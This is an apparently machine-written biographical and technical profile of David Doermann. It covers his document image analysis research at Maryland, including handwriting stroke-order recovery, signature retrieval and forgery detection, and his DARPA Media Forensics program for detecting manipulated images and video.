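# David Doermann: from document image analysis to DARPA and the University at Buffalo

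## Who is David Doermann, and what is document image analysis?

David Doermann is an American computer scientist whose main field is document image analysis, which means turning a picture of a page into structured information, such as where the text, tables, signatures and logos are and what they contain. He trained at the University of Maryland and stayed on its research faculty for 25 years. From 2014 to 2018 he also managed research programs at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where he started a program on detecting manipulated images and video. In 2018 he moved to the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), where he now chairs the computer science department.

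Doermann's own CV gives this outline:

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| December 1986 | Bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics, Bloomsburg University of Pennsylvania |
| December 1989 | Master's degree in computer science, University of Maryland, College Park |
| May 1993 | Doctorate in computer science, University of Maryland, College Park |
| April 1993 – August 2018 | Research faculty, University of Maryland |
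| April 2014 – April 2018 | Program manager, DARPA |
| August 2018 – present | Professor, University at Buffalo |
| October 2023 – present | Department chair, University at Buffalo |

The Maryland and DARPA rows overlap because the CV counts the DARPA years as part of his Maryland appointment. The CV dates his move to Buffalo to August 2018, but *David Doermann*, an older profile from his Maryland employer, the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), gives April 2018. His DARPA term ended that April, which may explain the difference.

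Buffalo's pages also give different versions of his present title. His homepage, University at Buffalo's *David Doermann, PhD*, listed him in August 2026 as Professor of Empire Innovation and department chair. A short biography from the University at Buffalo still has "interim chair", and the welcome letter by Doermann, *Chair's Welcome*, has "Department Chair" under the photograph and "Interim Department Chair" under the signature. The letter cites a ranking for 2020–2023, so it probably dates from early in his term. The three new engineering chairs announced in the university's *Here is how we elevate leaders during a critical phase* (2026) did not include one for computer science. He was therefore most likely the full chair in late 2026.

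### From a scanned page to searchable text

The publisher of a collection edited by Baird, Bunke and Yamamoto defines document image analysis as the "automatic computer interpretation of images of printed and handwritten documents", including drawings, maps and music scores.

A scanner records a page as a grid of pixels. At 300 dots per inch, a US letter page (8.5 by 11 inches) becomes 2,550 × 3,300 pixels, or about 8.4 million. Even at one bit per pixel, for black or white, the image takes up roughly 1 MB, while a typed page of 3,000 characters takes up about 3 KB as text. The image is some 350 times larger than the text, but a computer cannot search it for a word because nothing in it labels which pixels belong to a letter, a signature, a photograph or a coffee stain.

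A program has to work out those labels, traditionally in stages. The doctoral thesis *Adaptive methods for robust document image understanding* (2013) covers the stages in a typical order: quality checks, image enhancement, conversion to black and white, tilt correction, page segmentation and analysis of the logical layout.

The early stages clean up the image. One of them, binarization, reduces it to black and white by choosing a brightness below which a pixel counts as ink. Using one cutoff for the whole page is fast, but it fails where a shadow falls near the spine of a book, because shaded paper can be darker than faint ink elsewhere. Local methods compare each pixel with its surroundings, which works better but traditionally took much longer. Shafait's dissertation on layout analysis presents a local method that matches the quality of conventional ones and runs about 20 times faster,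 close to the speed of a single cutoff.

Even a slight tilt matters. If a page lies tilted one degree on the scanner glass, a line of text drifts by about 45 pixels from one edge of the page to the other, and single-spaced lines of 12-point type are only about 50 pixels apart. A program that read straight along the pixel rows would start in one line and end almost in the next.

Page segmentation then divides the image into regions, for instance by looking for the white gaps between blocks. The program labels each region as text, table, picture, signature or logo, since each kind needs different processing. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of characters into machine-readable text, comes only after this and is one step within document image analysis. OCR software mistakenly given a photograph may well return a string of meaningless letters.

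Even if OCR is perfect, the system must still determine the reading order. On a two-column page, the next line is the one below in the same column, although the nearest text may be the line to the right. Mistakes in an early stage affect all later ones. If segmentation merges the columns, for example, every sentence can be wrong even though OCR reads every character correctly.

The last step is retrieval, finding the right page among thousands or millions. *Intelligent Data Retrieval from Raster Images of Documents*, by Srihari, Lam and colleagues, described a digital library that answers requests with data from inside scanned pages. They worked at the university in Buffalo, which had a center for document analysis long before Doermann arrived. The stages still describe the problem, but recent vision-language models can go from page image to text in a single pass. In the early 1990s, when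 Doermann wrote his doctoral thesis, researchers built most of the stages separately and by hand.

### Training under Azriel Rosenfeld

Doermann's doctoral adviser was Azriel Rosenfeld, one of the founders of computer vision. According to the IT History Society's *Azriel Rosenfeld* (2015), Rosenfeld earned a doctorate in mathematics at Columbia University in 1957, after being ordained as a rabbi and earning a doctorate in Hebrew literature at Yeshiva University. He founded and directed Maryland's Center for Automation Research.

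The publisher's note to Rosenfeld (1981), *Image Modeling*, describes Rosenfeld as widely regarded as the world's leading researcher in computer image analysis. Publishers often praise their authors, but his colleagues also thought highly of him, and in 2007 the field set up a lifetime achievement award in his memory. The recipients listed in *PAMI Azriel Rosenfeld Lifetime Achievement Award*, from the IEEE Computer Society's committee for pattern analysis and machine intelligence (TCPAMI), include Tomaso Poggio, Shimon Ullman and Ruzena Bajcsy. Rosenfeld's history of the subject, *From Image Analysis to Computer Vision* (1998), traces the idea of extracting information from digitized images back almost to the first available digital computers.

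Doermann finished his thesis, *Document Image Understanding: Integrating Recovery and Interpretation* (1993), under this adviser. In computer vision, recovery usually means reconstructing something that was lost when the image was made, such as the depth of a scene in a flat photograph. Interpretation means deciding what the marks in the image are. Judging from the papers he published in the same years, Doermann argued for doing the two together, so that traces in the ink help identify the writing and knowledge of how people write helps settle what an ambiguous trace means.

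Doermann studied how the hand produces writing as a subject of its own. The publication list on UMIACS's *David Doermann* page includes a 1992 paper on simulating pressure variations in handwriting and a 1994 journal paper on how the grip on a pen affects the strokes.

### Recovering the order of pen strokes

The handwriting work with Rosenfeld is where the idea is easiest to follow. It began as a Maryland technical report in 1991. The conference version, by Doermann and Rosenfeld (1992), *Recovery of Temporal Information from Static Images of Handwriting*, came a year later, and a longer version appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 1995, in volume 15. (UMIACS lists the journal article under 1994 and volume 52, both wrong.)

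Doermann's companion paper *Temporal clues in handwriting* describes two forms of handwriting data. On-line data comes from a tablet or similar device and records the pen's position from moment to moment. Off-line data is an image of the finished writing. Programs had been fairly successful with on-line data, but it must be recorded as the person writes, so it can't be collected for a letter that is already on paper.

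Handwriting on paper does not preserve the order of the strokes, the direction in which the pen moved, or where it lifted. Most people draw an X as two crossing lines, but two angles that touch at their points leave the same shape. Even if we know the writer drew two lines, either may have come first and each may have run in either direction, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. A short word that divides into eight segments allows 8! = 40,320 orders. With two directions for each segment, there are 2⁸ × 8!, or more than 10 million, possible pen paths, not counting those in which the pen went over a segment twice.

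Doermann and Rosenfeld started from the experience of forensic document examiners, who can often tell from the paper alone how the pen moved. For example, the ball and housing of a ballpoint pen can leave fine uninked lines, called burr striations, within a stroke. On a curve, these lines run from the inside of the bend toward the outside in the direction of travel, so an examiner with a microscope can tell which way the pen moved. The 1995 article cites a forensic study of this effect.

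Their contribution was to organize such evidence for a machine by sorting the clues into local, regional and global ones. Later researchers still credit them with this classification, as Bhunia, Bhowmick and colleagues do in *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery using End-to-End Deep Encoder-Decoder Network* (2018). Roughly, a local clue lies within a small piece of one stroke, like the striations. A regional clue concerns strokes that are close together, such as which two arms of a crossing continue each other most smoothly. A global clue concerns the whole sample, such as the general left-to-right movement of English.

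Each clue settles little on its own, so the method combines them. In the earlier example of the X, smooth continuation through the center favors two crossing lines over two angles. If one of the lines bends a little, its striations show the direction in which it was written. The order of the two lines may remain unknown until something else in the word determines it. Doermann and Rosenfeld proposed a control structure that combines these partial answers and uses knowledge of the writing process to choose between readings that fit the ink.

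The most radical part of Doermann and Rosenfeld's proposal was to drop two standard cleaning steps. Standard programs of the time reduced the image to black and white and then thinned every stroke to a line one pixel wide, which is convenient for recognizing shapes. But a pen stroke half a millimeter wide covers about six pixels at 300 dots per inch, and thinning discards all but one of them, along with the shading and edges where many of the clues are. Doermann and Rosenfeld therefore wanted to describe strokes, and parts of strokes, from the fuller image.

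Doermann and Rosenfeld report that their framework extracts individual clues reliably, and they go through examples in which the clues resolve an apparently ambiguous case. Their summary contains no recognition rate, so the work is best read as a design with demonstrations of its parts. It does not show how much a complete system would gain.

Others later measured how useful stroke order is. At a workshop in September 2000, Lallican, Viard-Gaudin and Knerr presented *From Off-line to On-line Handwriting Recognition*, which reports tests on a collection of words from about 700 writers, with each word stored as both a scan and a recorded pen path. Their program divides the scanned word into segments and scores each possible link between segments by how smoothly one continues into the other. It looks for the best-scoring paths through the word, and a word recognizer chooses among them.

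The program recognized 93% of 10,448 test words when it could choose among 36 candidate orders, against 90.2% without this procedure. With the true order from the pen recordings, it recognized 94.5%, so the procedure closed about two thirds of the gap. But the vocabulary had only 197 words, and Lallican and colleagues expected more confusion with a larger one. They also found that the program recognized 15 to 20% of the test words correctly despite reconstructing their order poorly. These results support the premise that order helps recognition, but they don't test Doermann and Rosenfeld's clues, since the program relied on different evidence.

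The problem is still a live one, with different tools. Neural networks now learn the habits of writers from recorded pen movements, where Doermann and Rosenfeld had to state them as rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery via Autoregressive Ordered Stroke Instance Prediction*, still call the task inherently ambiguous. Their network predicts one stroke at a time, and each prediction depends on the image and on all the strokes before it:

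p(y₁, …, y_N | I) = p(y₁ | I) × p(y₂ | I, y₁) × … × p(y_N | I, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Here, I is the image and y₁ to y_N are the strokes in order. For every stroke, the network predicts the area it covers and the point where it starts, because the area alone does not determine the stroke's direction. A second network then draws the pen's path within the stroke.

The researchers score the result by aligning the predicted path with the recorded one and adding up the distances between them, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues score 53 on English handwriting, against 74 for the best earlier method, and 81 on Tamil, against 84. The size of the English lead is uncertain because they kept every recorded point of the pen path, while the earlier figures come from papers with different sampling settings. Wang and colleagues' own experiments show that sampling changes such scores considerably. The Tamil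 scores are more comparable because they followed the experimental settings of the best earlier method. They do not cite Doermann and Rosenfeld, and the first recovery method in their account dates from 1996.

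## What did Doermann and his Maryland laboratory contribute?

Doermann's work on stroke order dealt with one piece of handwriting at a time. He went on to direct Maryland's Language and Media Processing Laboratory (LAMP), which worked on whole archives of scanned letters, forms and video. Much of its research concerned handwriting on business papers, particularly signatures.

### What LAMP was for and who paid

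Doermann writes in his CV that he established the Language and Media Processing Laboratory (LAMP) to meet growing demand from the US intelligence community. Its teams came from computer science, engineering, linguistics and the university's information school, and he worked with government organizations in both classified and unclassified settings. The laboratory's home page (2001) described its media group's aim more generally, as giving people access to large, mixed collections of documents, images and video that nobody could search without automatic indexing.

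An intelligence agency would want this because it has to decide which captured papers to send to a translator. A box of them might hold typed letters with notes in the margins, in a language that few of the agency's analysts read.

These are some of the grants in the CV:

| Sponsor | Work | Period | Amount | Doermann's listed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Document image decomposition | June 1993 – December 1996 | $907,987 | Principal or co-principal investigator |
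| Department of Defense | LAMP | September 1996 – April 2007 | $9,051,812 | Investigator |
| National Science Foundation | Searching multilingual spoken archives | September 2001 – August 2007 | $3,300,000 | Investigator |
| Central Intelligence Agency | Assessing handwriting recognition technology | May 2006 – April 2007 | $94,075 | Principal or co-principal investigator |
| DARPA, with the research company BBN | Arabic document image analysis (MADCAT) | December 2007 – December 2013 | $1,650,000 | Principal or co-principal investigator |

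The Defense Department's grant for LAMP averaged about $850,000 a year for more than ten years. Doermann lists himself on it only as an investigator, so he can't be assumed to have controlled the whole sum. MADCAT was a DARPA program for turning images of foreign-language documents into English text. Philips, Hitachi and Panasonic also paid for smaller projects.

Sources differ on whether Doermann was director or co-director of LAMP. His CV lists him as director from April 1996 to August 2018, and DARPA's *Dr. David Doermann*, a biography from his time at the agency, also calls him director, but UMIACS calls him co-director. He shared the post in at least 2001, when the laboratory's contact page listed him as co-director for the media group and Amy Weinberg, a professor of linguistics, as co-director for the language group.

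Sources also differ on the starting date. The biography attached to a talk by Doermann, in *Document Image Classification and Retrieval*, lists him as co-director since 1993, the year he joined the research faculty. The large LAMP grant began in September 1996, which fits the CV better.

### Separating handwriting from print

A typed business letter often carries a signature, a date stamp and a few handwritten comments. OCR software built for print will turn the comments into nonsense, though they may be the most interesting part of the page. Old photocopies add specks, streaks and black smudges, some about as large as a word. *Machine Printed Text and Handwriting Identification in Noisy Document Images* (2004), by Zheng, Li and Doermann, offers a way to tell print, handwriting and noise apart. The full method is in Zheng's 2005 dissertation, *Handwriting Identification, Matching, and Indexing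 in Noisy Document Images*, which Doermann co-advised.

Earlier programs mostly tried to filter out noise beforehand, which works for isolated specks but not for word-sized smudges. Zheng treated noise as a separate class. The program cuts the page into blocks of about one word each and labels every block as print, handwriting or noise. The group had found in an earlier comparison that words were a reliable unit, because a single character may contain too little evidence and a larger zone may mix print with handwriting.

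For each block, the program can compute 140 measurements. One is the crossing count, the number of times a line of pixels changes from white to black. A horizontal line through the legs of a printed "m" gives a count of three, while a smudge may give one. Others describe stroke length, stroke direction and how much the boxes around separate pieces of ink overlap. (In printed English they seldom do, because each letter usually stands alone.)

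Zheng added measurements one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. The error rate was lowest, at 5.7%, with 31 measurements. It rose to 9.2% with all 140 because there were too few training examples for so many measurements.

The classifier is a Fisher linear discriminant, which reduces the measurements X to a single number:

Y = WᵀX, with W = S⁻¹(u₁ − u₂)

u₁ and u₂ are the average measurements of two classes, and S describes how much blocks vary within a class. The weights W are larger for measurements that differ a lot between the classes and little within them. The block goes to one class if Y is above the midpoint between the two class averages, and otherwise to the other. Zheng trained one such classifier for each pair of classes and combined their confidences. A support vector machine, a more elaborate classifier, did slightly better (96.0% against 95.5%), but Zheng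 preferred the faster method.

The program then checks each label against the neighboring blocks. If it has labeled a small word as noise but the words on either side as print, the small word is probably print too. Zheng expressed this with a Markov random field, a model in which each label depends on those nearby. It assigns an "energy" to the labeling of the whole page:

U = −w_s × (sum of the classifier's confidences) + w_p × (sum over printed-line patterns) + w_n × (sum over noise patterns)

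Patterns that were common in the training letters, such as three printed words in a row, lower the energy U. Handwriting is rare, so a plain frequency count would bias the program toward relabeling it as something else, and so Zheng corrected for how common each class is. The program changes whichever single label lowers U the most, and repeats this until no change lowers it further.

Zheng's data were 318 letters from the tobacco industry's litigation archives, 224 for training and 94 for testing. The test letters contained 28,730 blocks, of which only 701 were handwriting:

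| Result on the test letters | Before checking neighbors | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks labeled correctly | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Handwriting found | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| Share of "handwriting" labels that were right | 62.9% | 83.3% |

The last row matters most to someone searching for annotations. Before the check, about 385 blocks of print or noise were mixed in with some 650 real handwritten words. The check reduced those blocks to about 130. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Zheng adjusted the weights by hand for the best accuracy, apparently on the same 94 letters.

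Removing the noise also improved page segmentation. Docstrum, a widely used segmentation program, correctly found 53.0% of the printed zones on the original pages and 78.0% on the cleaned ones.

The method worked on a Chinese example after retraining but did poorly on Arabic. Joined letters are good evidence of handwriting in English, but printed Arabic letters are joined too. Zheng thought handwriting and print would be easier to tell apart in Arabic by whole lines than by words, but extracting the lines from a messy page was also hard. LAMP worked on this problem during the MADCAT years. UMIACS lists a 2009 paper on removing ruled lines from handwritten Arabic pages and a 2010 paper on separating the lines of text on such pages.

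### Finding documents by signature

Once a program can find handwriting, it can search for a particular person's signature. OCR is little help here because signatures may not contain legible letters, so *Signature detection and matching for document image retrieval* (2009), by Zhu and others including Doermann, describes a system that compares signatures by shape. The user supplies one example, and the system returns the documents with the most similar signatures.

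Another dissertation that Doermann co-advised, Zhu's *Content Recognition and Context Modeling for Document Analysis and Retrieval* (2009), gives the details. The system must first find the signatures. It blurs and shrinks the page, which closes small gaps in the pen strokes and merges lines of print into blobs. It then traces the edges of the remaining shapes. It does this at more than one scale because a faint signature may form a connected shape only in a coarser image.

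Zhu then needed a score for how much an outline looks like flowing handwriting. The wrist limits how a pen can swing, so Zhu modeled a signature as a chain of small elliptical arcs. Consider two points on an outline, E₁ and E₂. The image shows the direction of the edge at each one, which gives two tangent lines, and these meet at a point O. Zhu wrote the family of curves that join the two points and touch both tangents as:

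l² − λt₁t₂ = 0

The equation l = 0 describes the straight line through the two points, t₁ = 0 and t₂ = 0 are the tangents, and λ controls how far the curve bulges. At λ = 0 the curve is straight. As λ increases it becomes a more and more curved piece of an ellipse, until at a value λ₀ the ellipse opens into a parabola. Zhu used this upper limit as the score for the pair. It works out to:

λ₀ = 4 × |OE₁| × |OE₂|

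Doubling the size of a loop therefore quadruples the score of each pair of points on it. The program adds the scores for all pairs on a connected outline. It then takes the highest-scoring outlines as the cores of signatures and attaches nearby pieces that continue them. Flowing handwriting typically scored more than ten times as high as print of the same size.

In the early 1990s, Doermann and Rosenfeld tried to recover the order of a writer's strokes from the ink. Zhu considered this too unreliable for real documents and designed both the detection and the matching to work without knowing the stroke order.

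To match two signatures, the program samples points along their outlines, 200 in the experiments, and works out which points correspond. It then combines four measures of difference:

- how differently the other points are arranged around each point
- how much one shape must bend to fit the other
- how unevenly it must stretch
- how far apart the matching points remain after the fit.

For the third measure, Zhu took the logarithm of the ratio between the larger and the smaller stretch. Uniform changes in size do not count, since people sign larger or smaller depending on the space available, so a signature twice as large in both directions scores zero. One that must stretch 20% more in width than in height scores log 1.2, or about 0.18.

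Zhu tested the system on Tobacco-800, a public set of 1,290 pages with 900 labeled signatures, and on 169 mostly handwritten Arabic pages with 149 signatures. At a setting that gave about three false alarms per ten pages, it found 92.8% of the signatures in Tobacco-800 and 86.6% of those on the Arabic pages.

Zhu scored retrieval by average precision, which rewards a system for putting the right documents near the top. In one example, eight of a person's nine other signatures were among the first nine results and the ninth came twelfth:

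(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 8/9 + 9/12) / 9 = 96.0%

(The 8/9 is because someone else's signature ranked eighth, pushing the eighth correct one to ninth.) The average over all Tobacco-800 queries was 90.5% with one example signature and 93.2% with three. The best of the four measures reached only 66.9% alone, so most of the system's advantage came from combining them.

In a field test on 32,706 other pages, 880 of the system's top 1,000 detections were real signatures. The dataset came from a project sponsored by ARDA, a research funder for the US intelligence agencies. The system missed signatures with badly broken strokes and sometimes mistook flowing handwritten notes for signatures. Zhu concluded that shape alone could not always distinguish the two. In the conference version, *Signature-Based Document Image Retrieval* (2008), Zhu, Zheng and Doermann wrote that, to the best of their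 knowledge, theirs was the first automatic system of its kind.

### Detecting forged signatures

Retrieval finds documents that appear to carry a person's signature, but the signature may be forged. Doermann had already worked on this problem with his former adviser Rosenfeld and their student Jinhong Katherine Guo. The forgeries they studied were imitations of handwritten signatures on paper, not digitally altered images.

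Researchers classify forgeries by how much the forger knows. In a random forgery, the forger has not seen the real signature, and tests usually substitute another person's signature. In a simple forgery, the forger knows the name but has not seen the signature. In a skilled forgery, the forger has practiced copying it. The group's early paper *Local correspondence for detecting random forgeries* dealt with random forgeries, the easiest case, and *Off-line skilled forgery detection using stroke and sub-stroke properties* (2000) dealt with skilled ones, the hardest. *Forgery Detection by Local Correspondence*, a long journal article by Guo, Doermann and Rosenfeld (2001), covers both.

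A skilled forgery has roughly the right overall shape, so Guo and colleagues compared small pieces. Their program divides the questioned signature into consecutive stroke segments and matches each one to a segment in a model of the genuine signature. It compares the geometric properties of each pair and adds up the differences, giving the most weight to the properties that depend most on the writer. If no good match exists, the total is high and the program rejects the signature as a random forgery. It rejects many simple forgeries in the same way. To detect skilled forgeries, it examines the writer's habits within the segments.

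Zhu later compared signature verification methods on a collection of 800 signatures from 20 people, using half for training:

| Method | Genuine signatures rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1.66% | 1.10% |
| Zhu | 0.50% | 0.21% |

The first row almost certainly refers to the 2001 method. The collection contains only random forgeries, so neither row measures how well the methods detect a practiced imitation. The numbers are also small, since 0.50% of the 400 genuine test signatures is two signatures.

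In the 2015 dissertation *Searching Heterogeneous Document Image Collections*, Jain, another of Doermann's students, looked at how to find differences between two scans of what should be the same document. Jain's example was a contract that the parties email back and forth, where a small change to the wording can have serious consequences.

### Video, image quality and deep learning

LAMP also applied its methods to video. Doermann co-supervised Huiping Li's 2000 dissertation on text in digital video, and a University at Buffalo publication list includes a paper by Li, Kia and Doermann on enhancing such text. Captions and street signs can help people search video, but the letters are often small and blurred, and the background moves. A caption usually stays on screen for many frames, though, so a program can combine several views of the same word.

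In 2012 the group also worked on no-reference image quality assessment, which judges an image without comparing it to the original. Comparison is the simplest way to measure damage, but someone with a box of old photocopies has no originals. LAMP's method used a visual codebook, a collection of typical small image patches. A program can describe an image by the patches it contains and learn which descriptions go with poor quality. UMIACS also lists a 2012 paper on predicting OCR accuracy, which would let an archive rescan bad pages before wasting time on them.

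By the end of his time at Maryland, Doermann was working on much larger collections. In his talk on document retrieval, he described methods that scale to millions of pages. One compares layouts by dividing each page into smaller and smaller parts and counting the kinds of visual detail in each, so it can match invoices with other invoices, for example, even if OCR can't read them.

Deep learning has since changed how researchers approach most of these tasks. Zheng had to devise 140 measurements and find out which were useful, whereas a deep network learns its own from labeled examples. For Arabic, Zheng expected that someone would have to design new features. A researcher today would more likely collect labeled Arabic pages and train a network on them. That takes less ingenuity but usually more data, and the network's mistakes are harder to explain. The 2026 network by Wang, Zhang and colleagues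 applies deep learning to stroke recovery, Doermann's first subject. LAMP had begun to adopt deep learning by 2015, when Doermann's student Le Kang completed a dissertation on its use for documents and natural images.

### Journal, conferences and company

Doermann was also a founding editor of the *International Journal on Document Analysis and Recognition* (IJDAR). In his CV, he lists himself as founding editor-in-chief from 1995 to 2005 and as managing editor since then. UMIACS calls him a founding co-editor, which suggests that he shared the job.

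Planning for IJDAR probably began in 1995. The journal published volume 11 in 2008 and volume 16 in 2013, which at one volume a year puts the first in 1998. Doermann still writes for it, and the bibliography *David S. Doermann* includes a 2025 article there on recognizing text in Indian scripts.

The field's main meeting is the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR). According to his CV, Doermann was its program chair in 2007 and its general chair in 2013 (in Washington) and 2023. UMIACS lists the 2013 conference among meetings where he was "general chair or co-chair", without specifying which. He also organized a symposium on document image understanding technology from 1995 to 2005. With Karl Tombre, he edited the *Handbook of Document Image Processing and Recognition* (2014).

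Outside the university, Doermann co-founded Applied Media Analysis in College Park in 2001 and was its president until 2014, the year he joined DARPA. The company adapted image processing and document analysis software for mobile devices from different manufacturers and supplied annotated language data for training and testing. LAMP did related research, including a 2008 camera-phone program that identified banknotes for blind and visually impaired people.

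### Academic honors

Doermann's CV gives these honors and the reasons for them:

| Year | Honor | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Honorary doctorate of technology, University of Oulu, Finland | Contributions to digital media processing and document analysis research |
| 2011–2013 | Distinguished Visiting Fellowship, Royal Academy of Engineering, held at the University of Salford | Work on practical systems for mass digitization using cloud computing |
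| 2014 | Fellow of the IEEE, the engineering society | Research and development of automatic analysis and processing of document page images |
| 2014 | Fellow of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) | Contributions to document image analysis and service to the association |

UMIACS also reports the Oulu doctorate, and DARPA gives the same reason for the IEEE fellowship. The service that the IAPR recognized probably included Doermann's work on its publications and publicity committee, where he served from 2001 and was chair from 2010 to 2014.

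## What did he do at DARPA, and how did its Media Forensics program work?

DARPA had funded some of LAMP's research on Arabic documents under MADCAT. Doermann was a program manager at the agency from April 2014 to April 2018 and helped decide which research it would fund.

### A program manager's job

DARPA has no laboratories. It hires program managers for a few years each, often from universities or companies, and expects them to find problems that a few years of research might solve. The manager divides the problem into parts, writes the call for proposals, helps choose the teams and oversees their funding and tests. The job also includes "transition", which means getting a military or intelligence office to use the results. Doermann describes similar duties in his CV and adds that he had to build consensus among the teams.

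Much of his portfolio concerned language and speech. According to the University at Buffalo's *UB launches artificial intelligence institute* (2018), he developed, selected and oversaw about $150 million in research and funding. The announcement lists machine translation, media forensics and several kinds of voice analytics, such as identifying speakers and searching recordings for a keyword. His CV also lists computer vision.

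Doermann was the program manager for Media Forensics (MediFor), according to DARPA's call for proposals in HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015). DARPA's staff biography of him doesn't name any of his programs. In UMIACS's *Integrating Science with Service*, he says of MediFor, "That was the one program I started and pushed all the way through," so he probably inherited some of the others.

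Doermann's whole portfolio had a budget of $150 million, which some profiles give as the budget for MediFor alone. The nearest figure for MediFor is the $68 million DARPA spent on digital forensics in two years, according to Futurism, which cites the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. That may include work outside MediFor. Defense One's *Image analysis research targets photo fakery* (2016) describes one project under the program, worth $4.4 million over four years.

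Doermann received two government awards for his work in this period. DARPA's director gave him the "Results Matter" award in 2016 for developing a successful program and getting its results into use. MediFor had just begun, so the award was probably for other work. The Under Secretary of Defense for acquisition, technology and logistics gave him an Award for Excellence for helping to get key technology to deployed troops. His CV lists this award without a year, but places it above the 2016 award in a list ordered from newest to oldest. He most likely received it in 2017, because the Pentagon split up that under secretary's office in early 2018.

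### Why he started MediFor

Media forensics means determining whether someone has altered an image, video or recording, and if so where and how. Doermann had worked on forgery at Maryland, but with signatures written in ink on paper.

The US government used to get much of its imagery from its own collection systems, whose integrity it could assure. DARPA's *Media Forensics* explains that, because of phones and digital cameras, analysts now had to deal with pictures taken by strangers. Even unskilled people could alter a picture convincingly, and each available forensic tool covered only part of the problem.

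Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) describes a missile-test photograph that Iran released in 2008. American newspapers ran it on their front pages before anyone established that it was doctored. Analysts had few commercial tools, so they relied on experience, which DARPA said made their work "more art than science".

In his *Statement for the Record* (2019), written for a congressional hearing, Doermann calls the analysts exceptionally competent but says that manual work could not keep up with the volume. An analyst who spends an hour on each image can check only about 2,000 a year.

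At the hearing recorded in the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), he said that when he conceived the program, he also worried that an adversary might one day invent an entire event, with photographs from several angles, video that seemed to come from different devices, and matching text. This could cause unrest or retaliation before anyone could refute it.

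DARPA published the call on September 29, 2015 and gave researchers until November 24 to respond. The program ran from 2016 to 2020.

### Three levels of evidence

GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* reports a talk by Matt Turek, who was running MediFor by then. Turek described three levels at which the program examined an image or video:

- **Digital integrity:** whether the pixels are consistent with one another. A region pasted in from another photograph may have different noise, for example.
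- **Physical integrity:** whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. Shadows should agree with the light, and a moving boat should leave the right kind of wake.
- **Semantic integrity:** whether the image agrees with other things known about the event, including other photographs of it.

A forger who pastes a boat into a photograph of a harbor may blend the edges well enough to pass a pixel check but get the boat's wake wrong. Even if the wake is right, another photograph from the same afternoon may show the harbor without the boat.

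Turek's example of a semantic check used the weather. Researchers took photographs with accurate metadata and used the metadata to look up the weather at the time and place each was taken. They then trained a deep neural network to estimate the temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst can compare the network's estimate for a questioned photograph with the weather records for the claimed time and place. If a photograph is captioned as Chicago in January and the network estimates 30°C, the caption is probably wrong, even if nobody has altered the image.

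Some teams built individual detectors, which the program called integrity indicators, and others worked on combining their results, which is harder than taking an average. A detector that compares the lighting on faces is useless on a landscape, so the program let detectors return no result. Two detectors that rely on the same compression traces also shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The planned platform would give each image or video a single integrity score, so an agency could sort a large collection and examine the most suspicious items first. It would also report what kinds of manipulation it found and how the forger performed them. Analysts need those details because brightening a photograph is very different from adding a missile to it.

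### A detector that counts neighboring pixels

One of the program's best image detectors, from the company Mayachitra, works at the digital level. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The detector counts how often each pair of red values occurs side by side. A row with the values 10, 10, 11, 13 adds one to the counts for (10, 10), (10, 11) and (11, 13). The counts for the whole image form a 256 × 256 grid called a co-occurrence matrix. The detector repeats this for vertical neighbors and for the other two colors, which makes six matrices.

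Editing changes these counts. Blurring makes neighboring pixels more alike, so the counts move toward pairs of equal values. Doubling every brightness value leaves only even numbers, so every odd row and column of the matrix is empty. Most edits leave subtler patterns, so Mayachitra trained a deep network to recognize them, using more than 86,000 images for training and validation.

The matrices do not record where in the image a pair occurred, so the method can judge an image as a whole but can't show an analyst which part is fake.

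On its developers' own images, the detector achieved an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On unfamiliar images from the program's final evaluation, the detector scored 0.81, still the best result of any team.

### How NIST tested the detectors

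The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an evaluation every year from 2017 to 2020. It first needed test images with a known editing history, since even experts can seldom reconstruct a series of edits afterward. NIST and its partners had people edit images with a journaling tool that recorded each step and the area it changed. Other software produced more variations automatically.

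Covering every combination of edits was impossible. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, calculate that testing 70 operations one at a time, at two strengths with 125 examples each, would take 17,500 images. Forgers usually apply several operations, and in the 2019 data the average was about four:

70⁴ × 2 × 125 ≈ 6 billion images

The actual test set for image manipulation had 4,000 images in 2017 and 20,000 in 2020. By then the program had six main tasks:

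- decide whether an image or video was manipulated, and mark where
- decide whether part of one image was pasted into another
- find the relatives of an image in a collection of up to two million
- work out which of those images came from which
- check whether a particular camera took an image or video
- check whether an image came from a claimed event, such as Hurricane Sandy or the Berlin Marathon.

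For marking the altered area, NIST used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the altered area the software marked, and FN is the altered area it missed. FP is the genuine area it marked by mistake, and TN is the genuine area it left unmarked. A perfect answer scores 1 and a random one about 0. For video, the same formula applies to stretches of time. Fiscus and colleagues give an example with 16 time segments, four of them altered. The software marks six segments, but only two of those are altered, so the score is 8/√2880, or about 0.15.

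Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, report the results of the 2018 evaluation, which attracted 25 teams. These are the best scores then and in 2020:

| Task | Measure | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting manipulated images | AUC | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Marking the altered area of an image | MCC | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Detecting manipulated video, without metadata | AUC | 0.59 | 0.92 |
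| Marking the altered part of a video in time | MCC | 0.09 | 0.003 |

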